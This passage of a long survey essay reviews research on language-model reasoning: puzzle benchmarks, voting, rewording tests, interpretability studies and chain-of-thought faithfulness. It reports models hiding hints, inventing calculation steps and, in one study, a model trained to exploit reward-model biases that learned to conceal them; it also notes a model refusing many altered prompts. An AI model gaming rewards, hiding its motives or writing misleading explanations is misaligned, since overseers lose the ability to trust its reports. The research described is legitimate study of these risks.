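The models could write about 64,000 tokens, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues add in a later version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the problem of length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks.

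Small errors that compound over many moves explain these results better than a missing method. A constant error rate of 1% per move would produce a similar collapse at a similar puzzle size. It would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, since a model that already has the method but sometimes makes errors applying it gains nothing from being given it again. The correct programs also support this explanation, though a model might have memorised a program for such a famous puzzle.

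River crossing is harder to explain this way. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 moves, but the 2025 models mostly failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest the web contains few examples of such puzzles, which would mean the models relied on having seen similar solutions. They accept that the puzzles with six or more pairs were unsuitable, and base their argument on the smaller ones.

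When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. Having so many pairs makes the solution longer but not much harder, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same simple steps for 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work. It seems to have been better at extending a pattern than at finding a solution under tight constraints.

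Shojaee and colleagues don't let the models run programs because they want to test reasoning itself, just as a teacher might ban computers from an integration exam. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do unaided. But people solving a thousand-move puzzle use tools too, such as pen and paper, and someone who needs the answer would judge the model and its tools together.

### Whether voting can remove the errors

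*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system called a language model separately for each move and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. It also discarded replies that showed signs of error.

This can work because requiring a larger lead makes a wrong move much less likely to win the vote. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the wrong move wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). With a lead of three, that is about one in a million, so a puzzle of this length would probably contain an error. With a lead of four, it is about one in 96 million, and the whole puzzle would be solved correctly about 99% of the time.

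Voting makes errors more likely if the model is usually wrong about a particular move. If it gets a move right 40% of the time, the correct move would win a vote requiring a lead of four only about 16% of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of counters change places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at a low reasoning setting, made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. These few moves differed between the models, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

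Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model plan eight moves ahead wherever its votes differed. A wrong move often leads to a dead end, which the model can detect if it plans far enough ahead. With 12 counters on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with voting alone to 56%. The model still relied on people for the solution strategy and on a program to divide up the task.

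Accuracy still collapses in newer models, but at higher levels of complexity. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine adjustable puzzles and found that accuracy fell sharply once the puzzles became complex enough. The point at which this happens matters a great deal for reliability, because a system that fails at 2,000 moves is still useful to someone whose problems take 50, provided they know the limit.

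### When only the wording changes

A reworded problem needs the same method as the original, so a model that has learned the method should solve both. A model that has memorised the original may solve only that one. *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers at Apple, took 100 problems from a well-known collection of school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models it tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning.

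Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. On the 100 original questions, a model with a long-run accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so it could easily do three points better on them by luck. The fifty variants of each question also aren't independent, because a model that misinterprets one will probably misinterpret the rest.

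They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which *GSM-Symbolic* had denied. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model may get a variant wrong even if it understands the question. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. These results seriously weaken the original conclusion, although the retest left out OpenAI's models and didn't cover the separate experiments in which *GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant sentences.

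*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. By contrast, an earlier study found that reordering the premises alone could lower accuracy by more than 30%.

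Harder tests still reveal weaknesses. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from two years of the AIME in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing two problems together. They always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts, so its results are weak evidence of whether it could have solved those problems.

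A model that is good at mathematics may still fail to unscramble text, so Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The last problem hadn't changed, so the models couldn't apply what they had learned about solving it equally well in every setting.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that some changes to olympiad-style problems still lower the accuracy of the most capable models available, including renaming variables, adding plausible but irrelevant facts and making a problem unsolvable. The report presents selected examples, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. The average drop in accuracy over a random sample of reworded problems measures reliability better than the worst case somebody can find, but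 the worst case matters more when a user's questions come from someone trying to mislead the model.

### Research-level mathematics

In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers from Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. By then Epoch had published a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two figures come from slightly different tests. Most of the improvement must be real, because even if 42% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, two or three correct answers out of the remaining 29 would be only about 10%.

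This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models merely repeat solutions from their training text. It fits better with the experiments described earlier, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. It also shows that claims about fixed limits can quickly become outdated, since someone who saw the 5% score might reasonably have concluded that the method could not solve such problems.

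In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker, so readers don't have to trust the model for those. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can prove new theorems, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so, because the 722 successes could have come from 1,000 attempts or from a million. This may not matter much in mathematics, where a checker can discard the failures, so the published proofs are all valid even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. At that success rate, a doctor or an engineer who has no checker and must act on the first answer would get a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000.

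### Success half the time and four times in five

METR's time horizons make the difference between ability and reliability easier to measure. The horizon described earlier is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is much shorter. In 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about an hour and its 80% horizon about 15 minutes.

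METR obtains these figures by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. With h at one hour, it produces these values:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 6 minutes 40 seconds | 90% |
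| 36 seconds | 99% |

If the curve kept this shape, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. The figures for very high success rates are rough, because a few faulty tasks in the test could change them greatly. Still, a company that needs 99% reliability can't tell from a 50% horizon which tasks it can safely hand over to the model.

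A model with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks might complete each task on half its attempts, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never the others. Retrying helps in the first case but not in the second, just as voting helps with random errors in a puzzle but not with hard moves. Deciding whether to retry therefore requires results from repeated attempts at the same task.

Long tasks remain difficult for the newest models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes, some of which require a chain of mechanical events. On 13-step tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 working through Anthropic's coding tool fell to roughly one fifth of their scores on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The tool probably contributed to this result, so testing a model alone may underestimate what it can do with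 its tools.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests simulated scientific discovery, where an agent has to choose its own measurements and work out the rules of an artificial world. A strong model answered most single questions but completed only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages. A scripted program used for comparison completed 13. If the stages were equally hard and independent, 8 out of 14 would correspond to a respectable success rate of about 93% per stage.

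The failures in still longer investigations suggest a more specific cause, poor note-taking. All 32 failed investigations used up their budget. In 29 of them, the model wrote fewer notes than its notebook could hold, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of view. The model may have been able to draw the right conclusions if it had kept the data. Better note-taking might therefore fix these failures without any improvement in inference, though the evidence comes from practice versions of the test.

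### Questions nobody has answered yet

In a proof or a puzzle, the model is given a goal, but research also involves deciding which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of these skills based on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results.

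The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have spent months on a question may be harsh on an agent that approaches it differently. But the graders knew the questions far better than ordinary reviewers would, and the agents could not have copied the answers from a published paper.

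The contrast with mathematics may come from what training can reward. Tests give a quick and fairly reliable check on whether a program works, so engineers can train a model on millions of programming tasks. There is no quick check for whether an experiment was worth doing. If that explains the difference, progress in mathematics need not carry over to open-ended research, because the model would have had much less practice judging its own ideas without a checker.

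Models may still acquire such judgement indirectly. Zhao and colleagues found that training on programming tasks also improved mathematics, and a mathematician choosing which lemma to try makes a decision rather like a scientist choosing an experiment. But a model that searches for proofs can learn from a bad choice within minutes, when the proof fails, whereas a scientist may need months to find out that an experiment was a mistake. Training on feedback that slow would be much more expensive.

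## What trained networks compute, and whether their written steps report it

A test score shows how often a model has been right, but not how it got its answers. The method determines where the model will start to fail, as it does for Block's machine that looks up stored replies. A model's chain of thought may not record its method, because a model can write down steps that had no part in producing its answer. Some researchers therefore study the calculations inside a network directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

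### Adding by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on the others, much as a table of stored answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

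The finished network treats each number as a rotation. At what Nanda and colleagues call frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn. The number 100 is then 12.39 turns and 50 is 6.19 turns, which makes 18.58 turns. The number 37 is 4.58 turns, so it ends at the same point on the circle. The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry such as:

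cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the position of the sum. This is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. At a single frequency some wrong answers come very close, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the scores for 100 + 50 would include these:

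| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

People can find patterns in almost any large set of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the calculation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the signals that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

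Although accuracy on new sums rose suddenly, the method behind it had developed gradually. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its scores hardly changed, but its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the five frequencies. It then shed the memorised answers and began to succeed on new sums. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorising, and without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

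The training data contained sums but no trigonometry, and nobody programmed the method. This is another counterexample to the strong form of the causal-adequacy premise, although the engineers' choices clearly helped. The architecture matters too. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work showing that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can solve the problem without the trigonometric identities. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model that received the numbers as images.

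This is about as strong as evidence from inside a network gets, because the explanation covers nearly everything the network does. But the network has symbols for only 113 numbers, so its method is general only within that range. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse a network that does one simple task, and their measurements don't transfer directly to larger models.

### From Dallas to Austin

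Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute consists of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or state capitals. The researchers then traced which features increased the activity of which others. They found a path from "Dallas"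 to "Texas", and another from "capital" to features that favour saying a capital. Together, the two paths led to "Austin".

The substitute only approximates the real model, so the researchers tested the path by changing the real model's calculations. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers also used a similar prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

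The model also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that didn't pass through Texas, so it was using a remembered shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. How much it relies on each could matter in practice, because such a shortcut helps only with cities that often appear near the name of their state capital.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The study shows that a language model can carry out two steps internally, but not how often it does.

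*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, provides a broader test. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They could then see which words a model was disposed to produce, even if it never produced them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

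The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The pattern for "spider" might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap could insert the new answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the patterns for the answers. The swaps of intermediate concepts typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the swaps of answers, which is expected if the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

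The failed swaps don't show that the model skipped the intermediate step, because the method recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token. Both studies also come from a company examining its own models. *J-Space*, an article on the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but that is much less than an independent replication of the main experiments.

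### Sums without carrying

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers differently from most people. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the sum as near 92 and another that uses only the last digits. The second path in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without carrying.

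This method is sound as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. If the estimate were further off, the last digit would still be right, but the answer would probably be wrong by ten. This kind of interpretation is useful because it predicts particular mistakes that researchers can look for.

The model also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside ordinary sums. In one text, it had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature was active there, and replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. At least for this step, then, the model had not learned a separate rule for each kind of text.

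By contrast, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that four other language models do arithmetic without a general algorithm. To find the parts of a model that do arithmetic, the researchers ran it on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem. If the answer changed, that component mattered. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the arithmetic performance of Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely. In the layers that produce the answer, only about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5%, were needed.

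Most of these units follow simple rules. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly increases the probability of every number in that range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units as rules of this kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. The same kind of mechanism already explained most of a model's arithmetic early in training, so it doesn't seem to be left over from a stage that later training replaced.

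Their evidence that many small rules work together is strong, but the contrast with algorithms is less clear. Suppose one rule limits the answer to between 150 and 180, another requires it to end in 8, and a third requires it to be below 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Rules about remainders can form a complete method, because the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock also combines several partial answers, none of which is enough on its own in practice.

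The important difference is that the rule for carrying works on numbers of any length, while rules about particular ranges do not. Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, and the study used only problems whose numbers and answers were single tokens, so rules about ranges within those limits don't cover seven-digit numbers. But a model that can reliably add single digits could still handle long sums by writing out one column at a time. Looking inside the network during a single answer would then miss the written steps, which are an important part of its method.

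### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would make the same advance.

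The researchers simulated planets moving around their suns according to Newton's laws and trained the network on the resulting positions. It accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. The force should fall with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far from its sun feels a quarter of the pull. The network's predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

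The test is based on the idea that how a learner generalises from a few examples reveals its assumptions. A physicist who knows a planet's position and the masses involved needs very little data to work out the forces. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general measurement that also works for games. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that has learned to track the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task about positions, and should usually distinguish between different positions. Instead, the models they tested tended to group positions by which moves were legal next.

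That grouping makes sense given that the model is trained only to predict legal moves. Distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves doesn't improve its predictions, at least until later moves make the difference matter. Something similar may explain the orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' very small pull on one another, so each simulated planet follows a fixed ellipse. A network that can recognise the ellipse and work out how fast the planet moves along it can predict the orbit without calculating any forces. Kepler also predicted orbits without calculating forces, so doing without them doesn't by itself show an inability to reason.

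The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction on one kind of data is weak evidence that a network has found a deep explanation, but not that gradient descent can't find one. This is consistent with the world-model theorems, which apply only to agents that do well under many different conditions or goals. The result matters for using a model on new problems, because models that scored better on the measurement also did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying structure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which takes up the same experiment, notes that even a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens did not learn to represent gravitational forces, and that the reason was still unclear.

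*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes, more generally, that using gradient descent to train a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the network has several disconnected versions of what should be one piece of knowledge, and entangled when abilities that should be independent interfere with each other. A network with fractured knowledge of addition might use one mechanism for "3 + 4" and another for "three plus four", so fixing an error in one would not fix it in the other.

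The main evidence for this hypothesis comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks that people bred through an evolutionary process were much better organised inside than networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Evolution and gradient descent are both mindless processes, but people guided the breeding here without a fixed target, so the lack of a target may matter more than the use of evolution. The evidence from large language models is also mixed. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 works in tables, citations and ordinary sums, which is the opposite of fracture. But Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important units for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. Fracture seems to be a matter of degree, and nobody can yet infer its extent from a model's test scores.

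### When the written steps are not the ones used

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of this in its calculations. The model had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and it had learned to add in whatever way lowered the loss, so there was no particular reason for its explanation to match its method.

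That explanation came after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it is more likely to be accurate. Researchers call written steps faithful if they correspond to the process that produced the answer. They usually can't observe that process directly, so they look for behaviour that would not occur if the steps were faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention hints that influence their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1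 in about two fifths.

These rates describe only the cases where a hint changed the answer. If hints changed 100 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentioned 25 of those hints, 75 chains of thought would have left out a decisive influence. The test would provide no evidence about the other 900. It is also unusual because the model can copy a suggested answer without any intermediate steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. If it cites different facts for each "yes", those facts probably did not determine the answer. Models trained to write long chains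 of thought did better, but they were still not entirely faithful. This method can detect some invented justifications, but it misses any that are consistent.

Another approach is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408, and a researcher changes the 68 to 78 before the model adds. An answer of 418 would show that the model was using the written number. An answer of 408 is harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the text or noticed the mistake and corrected it. If rewording the steps leaves the answer unchanged, the model was probably relying on their ordinary meaning and not on their exact wording.

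Lindsey and colleagues compared some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with the calculations behind them. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate directly, its written steps included using a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no evidence of any calculation. In a third case, the prompt said that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The problem multiplied the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The model produced steps that led to whatever final answer the researchers suggested, whereas with the square root it always reached 8.

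This is more direct evidence of unfaithfulness than the behavioural tests, because the backward calculation is visible. But the researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find. Their method also doesn't explain why the model attended to the suggested answer, and it could have missed calculations that the substitute features don't capture.

Measured faithfulness varies a good deal between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without similar training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one benchmark. Results also depend on which text researchers examine, since many models write a long private draft before a shorter answer for the user. Other work that *Lie to Me* cites suggests that the drafts may be more faithful than the visible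 answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same divergence in open-weight models. A company that checks only the visible answers may therefore underestimate how much it could learn from the complete record.

### Steps a model cannot do without

A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers once for each token it writes, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out without writing anything down. In the July 2026 study, the steps of a short calculation appeared one after another as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The pattern for 21 became the strongest about 71% of the way through the network, the pattern for 42 about eight percentage points later, and the pattern for 49 only in the final layers.

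The model would probably run out of layers on a calculation with twenty more operations. But if it writes "42", it can start again from the first layer with 42 as an input. The written number is then part of the calculation, and leaving it out would make the answer harder to reach.

The study also tested how a model performs when it can't easily hold such steps internally. At each position in the text, the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but at the heaviest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On school mathematics problems, removing the patterns hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

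The best explanation, which the researchers also give, is that the text replaced computation that the internal patterns would otherwise have done. The evidence is indirect, since useful steps can still leave things out or include false remarks. But it suggests that a chain of thought is most informative when the problem is too long to solve without one. METR argued in a 2025 blog post that written steps may be highly informative even if they are "unfaithful" by the usual tests. A model can't work through a plan with fifty dependent steps internally as easily as it can copy a hint. How far this limits hidden reasoning depends on the model, because a larger one may be able to do internally what a smaller one has to write down.

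The same study helps explain how a model's reports can differ from its behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It apparently used separate information to report the language and to write in it. If this is common, a model could misreport what is guiding its behaviour even if nothing in training taught it to hide the truth.

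Training can also teach concealment. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit some of a reward model's known biases. It also began to exploit biases that were only described in its training text, for instance by adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem. The training penalised the model for mentioning these biases, and it learned not to disclose them when asked. Inside the model, a feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversational format. Suppressing such features reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

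The result shows the risk of penalising a model for what it discloses in its chain of thought. If two attempts cheat and only one chain of thought mentions it, penalising the mention makes the other attempt more probable. Engineers who want the written steps to remain informative therefore have a reason not to train against them, even when they dislike their content. The researchers knew what to look for in this case, so the result doesn't show that they could find an unknown goal in an ordinary model.

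Faithfulness doesn't matter for some purposes. A proof that passes a proof checker is valid even if the model found the conclusion in some other way and wrote the steps afterwards. Mathematicians also publish proofs that leave out how they found them, and readers can still judge whether the theorem is true. But if a model recommends a medical treatment, its written argument may be all that a patient can assess. If the model recommended the treatment because the question said the patient preferred it, an argument that doesn't mention this gives the patient too much confidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

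## Whether the product of training counts as reasoning

A person who decides first and looks for reasons afterwards may find a good argument, but that argument isn't why they hold the view. The writer C. S. Lewis thought all human beliefs would be like this if nature were all there is, because physical events in the brain would produce each belief and the reasons for it would have no effect. A similar worry arises about trained models, since multiplications and additions produce every word they write. The causal-adequacy premise concerns where an ability comes from, whereas Lewis's argument concerns what explains each belief when somebody forms it.

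### Lewis's argument, premise by premise

Lewis presented the argument in *Miracles* (1947) as an objection to naturalism. The philosopher Victor Reppert later put it into explicit premises. Graham Oppy, in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, gives a version that follows Reppert's and runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody has rationally inferred a belief if non-rational causes fully explain it.
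2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes fully explain every belief.
3. So if naturalism is true, nobody has rationally inferred any belief (from 1 and 2).
4. People have good reason to accept naturalism only if they can rationally infer it from good evidence.
5. So if naturalism is true, nobody has good reason to accept it (from 3 and 4).

Oppy's list ends with the stronger claim that there can't be good reason to accept naturalism. This doesn't quite follow, because if naturalism is false, people can infer things rationally, and somebody might infer naturalism from misleading evidence. The weaker conclusion is still a problem for naturalists, because it means they can't both be right and have good reason for their view.

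Reese, in *An Overlooked Argument for God and Against Naturalism*, supports premise 1 with the example of an avalanche whose rocks happen to spell out "rest stop ahead". The message gives nobody a reason to look for a rest stop, because the rocks would have fallen there whether or not one existed. But this shows only that the message is unreliable. Nobody arranged a tree's rings to convey anything either, yet they are a good guide to its age because the tree usually adds one each year. However, premise 1 is about inference, and a tree doesn't infer its age, so reliability alone can't answer Lewis.

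The argument also applies to a trained model. Its parameters, the text it receives and some random choices fully explain what it writes. If all of these are non-rational causes, premise 1 implies that the model has inferred nothing, however often it is right.

### Causes and grounds

In February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised Lewis's chapter at a debate in Oxford. He had called natural causes "irrational", and she replied that most of them are merely non-rational. Someone who learns that a fever caused a belief has reason to doubt it, because fevers often produce false beliefs. Learning that neurons caused the belief gives no such reason, since neurons are also involved in true beliefs.

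Anscombe's more basic objection was that asking what caused a belief is different from asking what its grounds are. If a customer adds 12, 7 and 6 and concludes that he owes 25, he can give the sum as his ground for believing it. A physiologist could instead describe the events in his brain, but that description wouldn't make the sum any less valid. She held that if a man has good reasons, and they are genuinely his, his thought is rational "whatever causal statement can be made about him".

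*What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) compares the two editions of the book and concludes that neither side won the debate and both gained from it, though popular accounts often describe it as a crushing defeat for Lewis. For the 1960 edition, Lewis replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with 25 new ones. He dropped the word "irrational" and started from Anscombe's distinction between causes and grounds. "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster" gives a cause of the illness, while "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for believing that he is ill.

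Lewis then argued that the existence of a good ground for a belief does not make the belief an inference from that ground. Two jurors might hear the same conclusive evidence, and one might vote to convict because of it while the other does so because he dislikes the defendant's face. Only the first has inferred guilt from the evidence. The difference seems to be causal, because seeing what the evidence showed moved only the first juror. Anscombe's condition that the reasons be "genuinely his" assumes this difference without explaining it, so the revised argument is better than the original.

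Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, makes this point against Anscombe. The number 6 is perfect, meaning that it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, 1, 2 and 3. If someone answers "6" because she has worked this out, her reasoning is part of the cause of her answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete. Taliaferro traces this idea to Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates is in prison awaiting execution. His bones and sinews explain how he can sit there, but he sits there because he judged it right to accept his sentence.

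This argument convincingly shows that a full explanation must mention reasoning, but naturalists can accept that if reasoning is itself something that happens in the brain.

### Can a physical process be a rational cause?

Oppy takes this line, accepting premise 1 and rejecting premise 2. On his view, beliefs are brain states and inferring is a brain process, so when one belief leads to another by inference, its cause is both physical and rational. The argument from reason depends on the assumption that nothing can be both, which naturalists like Oppy deny.

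He adds that a belief can have some non-rational causes without harm. For example, the tree in his garden is non-rational, and it sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree there. Premise 1 is plausible only when every cause of a belief is non-rational.

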